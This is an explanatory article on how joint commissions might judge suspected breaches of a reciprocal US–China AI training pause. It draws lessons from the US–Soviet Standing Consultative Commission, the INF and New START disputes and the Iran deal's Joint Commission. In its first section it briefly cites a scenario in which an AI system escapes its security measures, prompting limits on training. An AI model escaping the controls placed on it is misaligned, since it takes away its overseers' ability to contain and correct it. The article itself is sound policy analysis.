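# Joint commissions for judging suspected breaches of a reciprocal AI pause

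## What would a joint commission do in a reciprocal AI pause?

A reciprocal pause is a halt to specified AI training that two states each maintain only as long as the other does. The idea comes from arms control, in which governments that distrust each other give up the same thing at the same time because neither would do so alone. One current proposal for the United States and China is Plan A, from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* (2026) describes it as an arms control deal that lets both countries take the time they need to become confident that their systems are safe, without worrying that the other will cut corners and race ahead. A pause can also be partial. In a scenario from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the United States and China restrict the size of new training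 runs after an AI system escapes its security measures, and the restriction could be anything from a slowdown to a full stop.

In a reciprocal pause, a government that believes the other has resumed training has a reason to resume too, even if the belief is wrong. A joint commission is a body that the parties to an agreement set up, and staff with their own representatives, to deal with questions of compliance. It would give a government that notices a worrying sign a step to take before resuming its own training.

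As of late 2026, no reciprocal AI pause between states is known to exist. The training pauses that companies announced in 2026 were their own decisions, not commitments between governments. Any account of how a joint commission on AI would work is therefore an inference from older agreements between adversaries, from formal models or from draft texts.

### What the pause would stop

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model or changes one. Chips process large amounts of data and adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defines the term to include both the first large run that creates a model and later adjustments to the finished model.

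A run's size is usually measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations its chips perform. The draft by Scher and colleagues would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, so one chip would take about 32 years to reach that limit. Ten thousand of them at half their peak speed would take a little over two days.

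Satellites cannot count FLOP, however. A rival can see buildings, cooling equipment, power lines and sometimes deliveries, and can use these to estimate how quickly a forbidden run could finish, but it cannot tell whether one has begun.

The chips used to train models can also run existing ones to answer users' requests. This is called inference. It doesn't change a model's parameters, and a pause on training would normally permit it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in which two leading AI powers stop research on more capable systems but continue safety research and keep adding hardware. In its main example, each country's computing power doubles every six months while both comply. On those assumptions, it is ordinary for a data centre to fill up with new chips during the pause, and an observer can infer very little from it about whether a country is complying.

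States would do much of this watching with national technical means, which are the satellites, sensors and signals collection they use to check another state's compliance without its permission. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which argues against racing to superintelligence, claims that a project on that scale would require massive data centre construction that such means could easily observe. That seems right about construction, but it doesn't settle whether they could detect what happens inside a building that both sides already know about.

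### A hypothetical case

Suppose State A and State B have paused training above an agreed size, but both may keep running their existing models. A sees power use rising at a data centre in B and new chips arriving there. B says it is only serving existing models to users. A must decide whether to resume training.

Nothing A has seen contradicts B, because more users and a secret training run would both need more chips and electricity. B's answer could also be true but incomplete, if the site serves an existing model by day and adjusts its parameters by night. Under Scher and colleagues' definition, that adjustment is training, but changing the instructions that users or operators give the model is not, because its parameters stay the same.

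### Triggers and resumption

A trigger is conduct by one state that, under the terms of the pause, entitles the other to respond or to resume training. Whether A's evidence establishes a trigger depends on how the agreement is drafted. If the only trigger is a training run above the limit, A has to show that the run took place. The negotiators could instead choose something easier to observe, such as a delivery of chips that B failed to declare. A could then prove its case from outside the building, but a clerical error by B might count as a trigger.

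In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) finds a similar trade-off in the conditions for relaxing a limit on training. The conditions that best reflect the real level of risk are generally the hardest to verify unambiguously. The trade-off probably applies to triggers too.

Obstruction could also be a trigger. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper largely from the research organisation RAND, notes that an agreement could define a refusal to cooperate with verification as a procedural violation. B would then have to answer A's questions even if it had done nothing else wrong, and A could complain about B's silence without having to prove that a training run took place.

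Resumption is a state's return to the training it had paused. It can happen by agreement, when both sides accept that the danger has passed or when a fixed term ends. It can also happen because one side withdraws or invokes a trigger. Finke looked at arms control and environmental treaties, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Paris Agreement, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole arrangement. These treaties deal mainly with a state that wants to leave before the goal is met.

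Finke recommends that an AI agreement require four months' notice before a withdrawal takes effect. He reasons that if a state outside the agreement suddenly acquired enough chips to catch up, the members should have time to stay ahead, and the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months.

State A must choose between withdrawing and invoking a trigger, and both have drawbacks. To withdraw, it would not have to prove anything about the data centre, though the treaty might require it to name the extraordinary events behind its decision. But it would have to wait out the notice period, giving B four more months of progress if B really is training. Invoking a trigger might let A act at once, but A would have to accuse B of a breach based on power readings and delivery reports. A government that wants to act quickly will be tempted to make that accusation.

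### How a false alarm ends a pause that both sides want

Gan's model shows why an accusation is dangerous even when both governments would rather keep the pause. He gives each country illustrative payoffs: 2.5 if both keep the pause, 3.2 if it advances secretly and meets no response (the temptation to cheat), 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it keeps waiting while its rival advances.

If A learns, correctly, that B has cheated, A restarts, because restarting is worth 1.0 to A and waiting is worth only 0.6. B can foresee this, which helps to keep B honest. But if the finding is wrong, A restarts while B is still complying, B sees A training and restarts too, and both sides' payoffs drop from 2.5 to 1.0. Gan assumes that every finding is truthful, and he accepts that false ones could make agreement harder.

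His figures can be pushed a little further than he takes them. Let p be the probability, in A's judgement, that B is cheating, and assume that B would answer any resumption by A with its own. Resuming at once then gives A 1.0 in either case. Waiting gives it

0.6p + 2.5(1 − p),

which is the better choice as long as p is below about 0.79. A should hold its fire until it is nearly four-fifths sure. The exact figure carries no weight, since Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, but the reasoning behind it does. The more a government values the pause over the race, the more doubt it should be willing to live with. The more it fears being left behind, the sooner it will jump.

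A commission changes this calculation if it can find out the truth while A still has time to respond. A then gets 1.0 if B cheated and 2.5 if B did not, which is better than resuming immediately unless A is certain that B cheated. This result requires that the inquiry be accurate and that A lose nothing by waiting for the answer. In Gan's model, waiting does no harm as long as A responds in time, but a real government would doubt that.

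False alarms also accumulate. If A reviews its evidence every month, and innocent activity in B produces a convincing false alarm in just 2% of reviews, the chance of at least one during a three-year pause is about 52%. The 2% is an assumption; nobody has measured such a rate. Game theorists have long recognised this problem in repeated games. *Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements* (2016) explains that when players see only an imperfect signal of each other's conduct, punishment phases may occur even though everyone is following the cooperative strategy.

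One remedy is to ask for more evidence before acting. *Test-then-Punish* (2026) proves that players with imperfect information can sustain cooperation if they first run a statistical test on what they have observed, provided the test limits both false alarms and missed violations. The proof concerns games with many rounds, in which a player who misses one violation can make up for it later. A state will not expect that chance if it fears that a single secret training run could decide the contest.

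*The Manhattan Trap* argues that a pause could work with far from perfect verification, because cooperating is worth so much more than racing. Similarly, in Gan's example, a 32% chance of catching a secret advance in time is enough at the start of the pause to make cheating no more attractive than complying. But a state that cheats anyway still succeeds 68% of the time. A demanding standard of proof therefore suits State A only if it believes that B's leaders weigh the odds roughly as Gan's players do.

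### The four jobs of a commission

The parties might give a joint commission four jobs, and they can assign any of them without the rest.

| Job | What it would involve in the case of States A and B | What the parties have afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving a complaint | A presents its power readings and delivery reports, and B has to reply | A record of what A suspects and how B explains it |
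| Establishing facts | Experts check what the chips at the site have been doing | An account of the activity, perhaps with gaps |
| Deciding whether there was a breach | An authorised body compares that account with the limit in the agreement | A ruling for or against B |
| Authorising or restraining a response | The commission permits A to resume, or obliges it to hold back | A rule about what A may do next |

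Consultation means talks in which A, the complainant, and B, the accused state, explain their conduct and try to reach agreement. No participant has the power to rule on the dispute. Fact-finding means gathering and checking evidence without deciding whether anyone broke the pause. Adjudication means deciding that question, and it is done by a body with the authority to do so.

Establishing what happened does not settle whether it was a breach. Inspectors could find that B spent three weeks adjusting an existing model, and the two governments could still disagree about whether the pause covers such work. A ruling does not settle how to respond either. Gan points to a 1989 US government assessment of verification for START, the US–Soviet treaty on strategic weapons, which treated the collection of information, the strategic significance of any cheating and the availability of timely countermeasures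 as separate matters. If B exceeded the limit by a few per cent, it broke the agreement, but A might still be foolish to abandon the pause over it.

Most of the bodies that have heard complaints between adversaries did only some of these jobs. Writing for SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, in 1985, Krass described compliance procedures in arms control treaties ranging from a weak duty to "consult and co-operate" to formal consultative commissions. He thought even a commission's purpose must be "entirely on the side of preserving agreements and building confidence", which describes consultation. A commission of this kind would hear A's complaint and press B for an explanation, but if the explanation failed to convince, A would be no closer to resolving its complaint.

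Baker and colleagues list what a state could do with ambiguous evidence, in rising order of severity. In the data centre case, A would first ask B for clarification. It could then concentrate its checks on that site, for instance by sampling more chips or interviewing more staff. If doubt remained, B might let A's people see more than the agreement normally allows, possibly including B's own code. In an extreme case, A could demand that B switch the chips off during the investigation. The list ends with partial penalties, which would discourage B from combining many doubtful violations into a serious one.

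The sequence covers consultation, fact-finding and response, but it has no separate step for ruling on whether B broke the agreement. Baker and colleagues call the party that runs the checks the "Verifier", and in a pause between two states without a commission, that party is State A itself. A would bring the charge, investigate it and judge it, so B's government would be unlikely to accept the result.

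If B switched off the chips, its users would lose their service, and Baker and colleagues warn that the economic cost could be high. A would learn only that no violation was under way at the sites B had declared, and a hidden site could carry on. B would also want something in return for stopping lawful work on a suspicion. An interim standstill is a temporary duty that binds both sides. While the commission hears the complaint, B stops the disputed activity and A does not resume the work it has paused. An honest B would lose business during the standstill, and A would lose time if B were cheating somewhere else.

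## How did the US–Soviet Standing Consultative Commission handle complaints, and where did it fail?

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements, known together as SALT I. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, or ABM Treaty, restricted each country's defences against long-range missiles to two sites, and a later protocol cut this to one. The Interim Agreement capped the number of launchers for land- and submarine-based long-range missiles. Neither side could send inspectors to the other's bases, so each relied on its national technical means and decided for itself what they showed. The two governments created the Standing Consultative Commission to deal with whatever remained unclear.

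Much of what outsiders know about the commission's first years comes from the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), the record of a secret hearing that the government declassified within six weeks. It includes a State Department report on both sides' complaints and testimony from Robert Buchheim, then the US commissioner, and Sidney Graybeal, who had held the post from 1973 to 1976. Both men spoke well of the commission, but the Carter administration was asking the Senate at the time to approve a second treaty, SALT II, and the commission's record was part of its case.

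### The seven clauses of Article XIII

Article XIII of the ABM Treaty listed seven tasks for the two sides to carry out through the commission. Clause (a), which covered complaints, had them consider questions about compliance and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous". Under the quoted wording, a government could ask about something odd without calling it a violation.

Under clause (b), either side could name the information it needed to feel confident about compliance, but the other would provide it only voluntarily. Clause (c) covered unintended interference with national technical means. Another article already banned deliberate interference.

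Clause (e) came closest to giving the commission real authority. Under it, the parties would agree on procedures and dates for destroying or dismantling missile defences that exceeded the limits. Graybeal told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the procedures written in the commission bound both countries like any other international agreement. Under the remaining clauses, the parties would consider strategic changes that affected the treaty (d), proposals to strengthen or amend it (f), and further limits on strategic arms (g). Compliance questions under the Interim Agreement also went to the commission.

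Five of the seven clauses in the commission's mandate start with the word "consider", and none provides for a vote, a finding or a penalty. The commission could receive complaints, and it could help to establish facts if the accused state chose to supply them. The two governments kept the other two jobs that a joint commission might do, ruling on a breach and authorising a response. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019) points out that many multilateral treaties have a separate organisation to collect data and adjudicate disputes, but the US–Soviet treaties never had one.

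### Sessions, delegations and secrecy

The commission first met in Geneva on 30 May 1973. The two governments had agreed on at least two sessions a year, and either commissioner could call an extra one on reasonable notice. The first eight sessions lasted between two and eleven weeks, with gaps of up to five months between them, according to the dates in the CIA's *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)* (1976). The commissioners could send each other messages between sessions.

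Each government sent a commissioner, a deputy and as many advisers as it liked, and both delegations mixed soldiers with civilians. Graybeal, who had studied foreign missiles at the CIA for fourteen years, had a US general as his deputy. His first Soviet counterpart, G. I. Ustinov, was a general with a diplomat as his deputy. The commissioners took turns presiding. Nobody on the commission ranked above them, so it could make a decision only if both agreed, and the US commissioner could agree only to what his instructions from Washington allowed.

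The commission met in private, and its regulations allowed it to publish its proceedings only with both commissioners' consent. Graybeal said the negotiators of this rule had made clear that it gave neither commissioner a veto if the US government decided to publish. Buchheim thought privacy made the exchanges more candid. Soviet delegates tolerated almost any language in private, including the word "cheating", but objected to hearing it in public. They protested in 1975 about press articles that predicted accusations, and again in 1978 when the US government released a paper on compliance.

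Senator Edmund Muskie said that the public read specific charges of Soviet cheating but heard in reply only that the commission had resolved everything satisfactorily, so people were more inclined to believe the charges.

Complaints took up only a small part of the commission's time. Buchheim told the senators that it spent the overwhelming share implementing the agreements, largely by writing procedures and exchanging notifications. The two delegations therefore had routine work to do together even when neither was accusing the other.

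### What Washington chose to raise

A US complaint began with the intelligence agencies, which compared what they saw with the terms of the agreements. If something looked wrong, a working group from several departments reviewed the evidence and made recommendations, and the president decided whether to raise it. The agencies were supposed to describe Soviet activities and let policymakers judge whether those activities were violations.

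When Muskie asked whether there were guidelines for this decision, Buchheim offered a few from common sense. The United States should avoid questions that would expose its intelligence sources, were trivial, or would take more intelligence effort than the subject was worth. Each question also had to relate to a term of an existing agreement. Beyond that, he thought, officials had to judge case by case.

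Senator John Glenn suspected that an administration that had spent heavily on selling a treaty to the public would be reluctant to announce violations soon afterwards. Graybeal disagreed, because he thought an unanswered suspicion would grow and undermine the agreement. Both incentives were real, but the Senate could not easily tell which had more influence, because it did not receive the minutes of the working group that prepared the options.

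Deliberations in Washington also took time. The Soviet Union first tested a large new missile, the SS-19, in April 1973, but the United States did not complain to the commission about its size until early 1975. A CIA official explained that analysts had needed time to measure the missile, and Graybeal added that the government had argued over how to approach the problem. State A would face the same delay in acting on its power readings from the data centre unless it settled in advance who could decide to complain.

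By the 1980s, disagreements within the US government had grown. In the CIA's *SCC-XXIX Decision Document* (1985), several agencies set out options for the commission's 29th session. The covering memo called the executive branch "highly fractured" over its plans. The Soviets had proposed an additional method of dismantling submarine missile launchers. The State Department wanted to use the proposal as an opening to settle a dispute about Soviet bombers, the Defense Department wanted to reject it, and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wanted to delay an answer. The US commissioner could not negotiate in Geneva until the agencies' disagreement was resolved.

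### The complaints of the 1970s

The commission first took up compliance questions in early 1975, at a special session the United States had requested. By 1979 the State Department had listed eight US complaints and six Soviet ones.

One of the earliest US complaints proved to be a false alarm. In 1973 US intelligence noticed silos of an unfamiliar design under construction at several Soviet launch sites. The Interim Agreement prohibited new launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972, so the silos were illegal if they were meant for missiles. When US delegates asked about them, the Soviet delegates replied that they were hardened facilities for controlling launches. Further intelligence supported this answer, and the United States closed the matter in early 1977 without any change to the rule or to Soviet conduct. It had taken about two years of discussion to accept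 the explanation, and nearly four years had passed since it first noticed the silos.

The next complaint led to a new rule. In 1973 and 1974 the United States saw signs that a radar from the SA-5, a Soviet anti-aircraft system, was tracking long-range missiles during test flights. The ABM Treaty forbade the parties to test anti-aircraft equipment "in an ABM mode", meaning against strategic missiles. The Soviet side denied doing so and added that the treaty did not limit the use of such radars for safety or measurement at test ranges. The United States had itself announced in April 1972 that it would exempt radars used for those purposes. The tracking stopped soon after the complaint.

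The two sides then clarified the text. The Standing Consultative Commission's 1978 *Agreed Statement* defined when a missile, launcher or radar counts as "tested in an ABM mode". A radar meets the definition, for example, if it tracks a strategic missile in flight and guides an interceptor towards it, whether or not the interceptor hits. The parties also promised not to use air defence radars at test ranges to take measurements of strategic missiles, which removed the Soviet excuse. If it was unclear whether a particular radar met the definition, they would settle the case in the commission on "a mutually acceptable basis".

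The same statement settled a dispute about Kamchatka, a peninsula in the Soviet Far East. In October 1975 the Soviet Union installed a new radar there, which the United States identified as part of a missile defence system. The treaty allowed such radars at existing test ranges, but Kamchatka was not on a list of ranges that the US delegation had handed over in 1972. The Soviet delegation had neither confirmed nor corrected that list. When the United States asked about the radar, the Soviet side answered that Kamchatka had already been a test range when the treaty was signed. The United States accepted this, and the radar stayed. A list signed by both sides in 1972 would have avoided the dispute. In the agreed statement, the parties named two existing ranges for each country and committed to notifying the commission of any new one within 30 days of starting construction.

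In early 1976 the Soviet Union fell behind in dismantling old missile launchers. Once it had 740 launchers on submarines, it could add more only by retiring older launchers, and procedures written in the commission gave it four months to dismantle each of those. The United States saw that many would be late and decided to complain, but the Soviet side first admitted that 41 launchers were overdue. It promised to finish by 1 June and accepted a US demand that no more submarines with replacement launchers begin sea trials until then. The State Department reported that the Soviet Union met both conditions. The newspaper columnist Jack Anderson, citing CIA documents, claimed that the work had continued until October, and Graybeal told the senators only that the Soviets "did eventually get back on schedule". He knew of no other clear violation. The halt to sea trials resembled an interim standstill,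 except that it bound only the side at fault.

The main Soviet complaint was about the prefabricated shelters that US crews put over Minuteman missile silos while working on them. The shelters, used from 1973, covered about 2,700 square feet and stayed in place for between ten days and four weeks at a time. The Soviet side called this deliberate concealment, which the Interim Agreement prohibited. The United States replied that the shelters were only there to keep out the weather, but in 1977 it made them almost 50% smaller. When the Soviet side was still not satisfied, the United States stopped using them in May 1979. SALT II then banned shelters that impede verification. The last steps came in the SALT II talks, not in the commission.

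Other Soviet complaints were weaker. Soviet delegates asked about 177 old US missile launchers, although the United States had deactivated all of them by the end of 1966. Graybeal thought the purpose was partly to balance the American complaints. Buchheim had also noticed that when Soviet activities began to dominate the agenda, the Soviet side would find something for the Americans to defend. A commission on AI should probably expect a weak counter-complaint soon after every serious one.

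The commission could not resolve the dispute over the SS-19, a Soviet missile that broke no agreed rule. In 1972 the United States had wanted to limit the size of new missiles. The Soviet Union refused, so the US delegation announced its own definition of a "heavy" missile, which the SS-19 later exceeded. The commission discussed the missile briefly before the SALT II negotiators took over the question and agreed a definition. Buchheim conceded that statements by one side were useful for showing what it had in mind, but they did not bind the other.

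In a written answer for the hearing, Buchheim stated that in every case the Soviet practice had stopped or later information had removed US concerns. The individual cases mostly support him, but the stakes were often low. The State Department itself described the Kamchatka radar as strategically insignificant. Both governments were also trying to conclude another treaty, which gave them good reason to settle small disputes.

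### The Krasnoyarsk radar

A country that wants to defend its whole territory against missiles needs large radars, which take years to build. The ABM Treaty therefore restricted radars as well as interceptors. New early-warning radars had to be on the edge of the country's territory and face outwards, so that they could not track missiles over the interior or guide interceptors towards them. A state preparing a forbidden defence would have to break this rule long before the defence was ready.

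In the early 1980s the United States detected a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. It was more than 700 km from the nearest border and faced north-east across 4,600 km of Soviet territory. Discussions with Moscow began in July 1983, and the US delegation raised the matter in the commission that year. Podvig and Woolf, drawing on a Russian history of Soviet decision-making, write that the Soviet Union put convenience ahead of complying with the treaty when it chose the site.

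The Soviet delegation said the radar would track objects in space. The treaty allowed large radars anywhere for that purpose, but the United States considered the explanation implausible. The radar was angled to watch the horizon, as an early-warning radar must be, and its position filled a major gap in the Soviet warning network. In February 1985 President Reagan reported to Congress that the radar violated the treaty. When US delegates repeated this in the commission, the Soviet side protested that nobody could judge a radar before it was switched on and said that halting construction was "out of the question".

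The Soviet Union complained in turn that the United States was building new early-warning radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in Britain, far beyond the edge of its own territory. Podvig and Woolf think the objection had some technical merit, but Moscow never got the United States to drop its complaint in exchange for dropping this one.

In 1987 the Soviet Union allowed three members of the US Congress to visit the radar site. They largely agreed that the radar would be no good for directing a missile defence, but reported that its position and direction conflicted with the treaty. They also doubted that it would be much use for watching space. One of the Soviet representatives on the commission later told Podvig in an interview that the Soviet side eventually had to concede there that the radar was not much use for watching space.

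The United States increased the pressure at the treaty's five-yearly review in 1988. Reagan's instructions to the US delegation, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States as *National Security Decision Directive 313*, were to press the Soviet Union to demolish the radar's buildings and blow up their foundations. A freeze on construction would not be enough. If the Soviet Union did not comply, the United States would have to consider declaring a material breach, which can entitle the other party to suspend or end a treaty. The delegation was also to warn that the radar made it impossible to conclude START, which was still under negotiation.

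In September 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev agreed, in a letter to President George H. W. Bush, to dismantle the radar. His foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, publicly admitted the violation the following month. The Soviet Union then took the radar down, more than six years after the first US complaint.

The commission helped the two sides establish which radar was in dispute, where it stood and which rule applied, and the Soviet cover story grew weaker under questioning. Podvig and Woolf nevertheless conclude that the treaty's compliance process did not itself resolve the dispute. Gorbachev wanted START, and US officials had reportedly told his government that the Senate was unlikely to approve it while the radar stood. Stefanovich, in *The Enduring Complexity of Compliance Disputes*, adds that Moscow feared the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, which would clear the way for the Strategic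 Defense Initiative, Reagan's planned national missile defence. The two explanations are compatible, and by 1989 keeping the radar did the Soviet Union far more harm than good.

The six years of argument over the radar also did the United States little military harm, because the radar could not have contributed much to a Soviet missile defence. A government that suspected a secret training run would be far less patient.

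### Was the commission too weak?

Many in the Reagan administration thought the commission had failed. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, complained in November 1985 that it had become a carpet under which Soviet violations were swept. Years of private discussion had not stopped construction of the Krasnoyarsk radar, and critics feared that more discussion would make the violation look normal.

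The CIA's 1985 document describes two disputes that support their case better than Krasnoyarsk does. One was about the SS-25, a Soviet missile that the United States considered a second "new type" when SALT II allowed only one. The Senate had never approved SALT II, but both governments had made a political commitment to observe it. The agencies recommended telling the Soviet side that this violation was irreversible, because "knowledge gained cannot be eradicated". The Soviet Union could demolish a radar, but it would still know what its missile tests had shown. The same problem would arise in an AI pause if State B finished a forbidden training run, because its researchers would keep what they had learned even if B deleted the model.

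The other dispute concerned telemetry, the data a missile transmits during a test flight. SALT II banned encrypting telemetry if this impeded verification. The United States accused the Soviet Union of doing so, and the Soviet side asked which channels the Americans needed. The Americans declined to answer, presumably because the answer would have revealed what they could intercept. A complaint about anti-aircraft missiles stalled in a similar way. The Soviet delegates said they could not respond because they did not know what the US concern was based on. They may have been evading the question, but such a reply is hard to challenge while the complainant keeps its evidence secret. In 1979 Graybeal had said he knew of no case in which protecting intelligence sources had prevented the United States from explaining a complaint, but by 1985 that was no longer so clear.

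The commission's defenders could answer that critics blamed it for lacking powers that neither government had given it. Its task was to clear up misunderstandings and keep the agreements working, which is also how Krass described such bodies. Punishment was up to the governments. The United States could respond proportionately to a Soviet violation, refuse to sign new treaties, or withdraw, and it threatened these measures over Krasnoyarsk.

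This defence seems right about the commission's purpose, and US behaviour in the 1980s strengthens it, because Washington was discouraging the technical discussion that had settled most of the complaints of the 1970s. Before the October 1985 session, all the agencies recommended that the delegation concentrate on the president's findings about Krasnoyarsk, avoid detailed technical discussion and not renew an earlier offer of talks between experts. In his instructions for the 1988 treaty review, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States, Reagan also told the delegation to stay out of technical discussions. That year the United States tried to skip the second of the commission's two regular sessions.

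Political motives also played a part. The accusation about Krasnoyarsk became public shortly after Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, which was incompatible with the ABM Treaty. Podvig and Woolf note that the charge gave his administration an argument against the programme's opponents. The radar did violate the treaty, but this suggests that some officials valued the violation as an argument and were in no hurry for the commission to resolve it.

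The commission could still agree on rules for other subjects when both sides wanted them, even while the Krasnoyarsk dispute was deadlocked. In June 1985 the two sides signed a common understanding that restricted the operation of air defence equipment alongside missile defence equipment during certain tests. By September the director of central intelligence had seen no further cases of the kind it covered, although two related activities continued. Three months is too short a period to prove much about compliance.

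The critics had a stronger point about deliberate violations. Consultation works well when the accused state has an innocent explanation or has made a mistake it is willing to correct, but a state that has decided to cheat can keep answering questions for years. Someone then has to decide that the answers are no longer good enough, and Article XIII left that decision to each government.

### Later commissions and the missile disputes

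The treaties that followed SALT each had their own commission, and the commissions' experiences varied widely. START, which was in force from 1994 to 2009, prohibited the parties from adding warheads to an existing type of missile. In 2007 Russia tested its single-warhead Topol-M with several warheads and declared it a new type, the RS-24. Podvig and Woolf think the United States could have called this a militarily significant violation, because it allowed Russia to deploy hundreds of extra warheads, but the United States apparently chose not to. A new type had to look different from the old one, so START's commission agreed that Russia would attach a red-painted box to the container of each RS-24. Both governments wanted to avoid a dispute and used the commission to get around the rule, yet this would count as a success if the commission were judged only by how many disputes it resolved.

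The INF Treaty of 1987 banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. Inspections under the treaty stopped in 2001, and its Special Verification Commission did not meet between 2003 and 2016. Stefanovich, a Russian expert who relies largely on his government's statements, says that Moscow had its own complaints pending during those years, about US armed drones and the missiles the United States used as targets in missile defence tests. In Russia's view, the United States was not prepared to address them.

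In 2013 US diplomats privately accused Russia of developing a banned cruise missile, and in 2014 Washington did so publicly. The commission did not meet to discuss the accusation until late 2016. The United States named the missile, the 9M729, a year later, but did not explain publicly what it thought Russia had done until November 2018. According to US officials, Russia had tested the missile beyond 500 km from a fixed launcher and at shorter ranges from a mobile one. The treaty allowed long-range tests from a fixed launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft, but Russia could not then deploy the same missile on land. The case depended on whether both sets of tests used the same missile.

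Russia denied the violation. Podvig and Woolf believe the United States had convincing evidence but never showed it to Russia, although it shared some with NATO allies. The United States insisted it had given Russia more than enough information to identify the missile, and Podvig and Woolf agree that Russia almost certainly knew which one it was. But the two governments never agreed on the facts, as they had over Krasnoyarsk, where anyone could see the radar. The Obama administration also seems to have expected Russia to admit the violation before the two sides discussed a remedy, which gave Russia little reason to start talks.

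In February 2019 the United States gave six months' notice of withdrawal, and the treaty ended in August. It is hard to say how much difference an earlier meeting would have made. Relations had been worsening since 2014, Russian leaders had voiced doubts about the treaty, and the Trump administration was sceptical of arms control in general. Still, nobody convened the commission in 2013, before either government had taken a public position, when it had the best chance of telling a technical misunderstanding from a deliberate breach.

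New START, the strategic arms treaty signed in 2010, provided for inspections and a Bilateral Consultative Commission. The two countries suspended inspections in March 2020 because of Covid-19 and then could not agree on how to resume them. The commission was due to discuss the problem in Cairo from 29 November 2022, but Russia called off the session shortly beforehand, citing US support for Ukraine among its reasons. In January 2023 the State Department reported to Congress that Russia was failing to comply with the treaty by refusing inspections and refusing to convene the commission. The next month President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty.

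In effect, the United States treated Russia's refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, which Baker and colleagues suggest an AI agreement could also do. The Russian delegation still did not return to the talks.

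## How did the Iran nuclear deal's Joint Commission deal with disputes?

In July 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme, and China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States agreed to lift sanctions in return. The European Union also took part. The agreement, called the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), differed from a reciprocal pause because Iran gave up nuclear work and the others gave up sanctions. But each side kept its promises only if the other did, and they later disagreed about who had broken their promises first.

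The US–Soviet commissions had no deadlines and could discuss a complaint for years. The JCPOA's negotiators set a time limit for each stage of a dispute and a penalty at the end of the process. Hickey (2020), in *A quick guide to the JCPOA Dispute Resolution Mechanism*, calculated that UN sanctions could return as few as 65 days after a complaint. When France, Germany and the UK used the procedure, it took more than five and a half years.

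### Members and routine work

The Iran nuclear deal, whose full text is annexed to the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)*, created a Joint Commission of eight members: Iran, the six powers and the EU's High Representative for foreign affairs, who coordinated its work. *Annex IV*, published by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, sets out the commission's rules. The members met every quarter and whenever one of them asked. The coordinator had to convene a requested meeting within a week, or within three days if the matter was urgent. Proceedings were confidential. Each member had one vote, but nearly every decision needed consensus, so any member, including Iran, could block it.

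Like the Standing Consultative Commission, the Joint Commission had much to do besides handling disputes. It reviewed the design of a rebuilt reactor at Arak, for example, and Iran needed its approval before testing prototypes of new centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. A working group considered every proposed sale of nuclear-related goods to Iran and normally had 30 working days to decide. A second group heard Iran's complaints about sanctions it thought should have ended. This group also had 30 working days, after which any member could take the matter to the full commission.

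### From a complaint to the Security Council

Under paragraph 36 of the agreement, Iran could refer an issue to the commission if it believed another participant had failed to meet its commitments, and any other participant could do the same if it believed Iran had failed to meet its own. The commission then had "15 days to resolve the issue, unless the time period was extended by consensus".

A member that thought the issue was still unresolved could refer it to the foreign ministers, who had another 15 days on the same terms. Either party to the dispute could also ask for an Advisory Board to work alongside the ministers or instead of them. The board would have one member appointed by each side and a third, independent member. It would give a "non-binding opinion" within 15 days, and the commission would then have up to 5 days to consider it.

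| Stage | Time allowed | Could the parties extend it? |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Commission | 15 days | Yes, by consensus |
| Foreign ministers | 15 days | Yes, by consensus |
| Advisory Board, alongside the ministers or instead of them | 15 days | No provision for it |
| Joint Commission considers the board's opinion | 5 days at most | No |
| Security Council | 30 days | No, but the complainant could end the process by reporting a settlement |

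Extensions required consensus, including the complainant's agreement, so a complaining government that wanted to move to the next stage could refuse one. If the issue had not been resolved "to the satisfaction of the complaining participant", and that government considered it "significant non-performance", it could choose to stop carrying out its own commitments "in whole or in part", notify the Security Council, or do both.

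This process had no adjudicator. *The Dispute Resolution Mechanism that Could Lead to the Snap Back*, a 2020 legal commentary from Wolters Kluwer, points out that none of the deciding bodies was neutral, because the parties to the dispute sat on them. The Advisory Board came closest to adjudicating, but its opinion was not binding. The agreement also didn't specify how the two sides would choose the board's independent member, as Curtis and Lincy (2020) noted in *The JCPOA Dispute Mechanism*. Two governments that disagreed about whether one of them was cheating would therefore have had to agree on that member before the board could hear the dispute.

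### Why a veto could not stop snapback

Under snapback, suspended sanctions return unless the Security Council votes to keep them suspended. A resolution needs votes from nine of the Council's fifteen members and no veto from the five permanent ones: China, France, Russia, the UK and the US. Russia or China could have used a veto to stop a Western government from punishing Iran if that had required a new resolution.

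Under the 2015 resolution, once a participant notified the Security Council of significant non-performance, the Council had 30 days to vote on a draft resolution to continue sanctions relief, rather than one to reimpose sanctions. If no member submitted a draft within ten days, the Council's president had to do so. If the draft failed for any reason, the six old sanctions resolutions applied again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day. Russia could vote for the draft but could not make it pass, and a complainant that was a permanent member could veto it. The Council could "decide otherwise", but only through another resolution open to the same veto.

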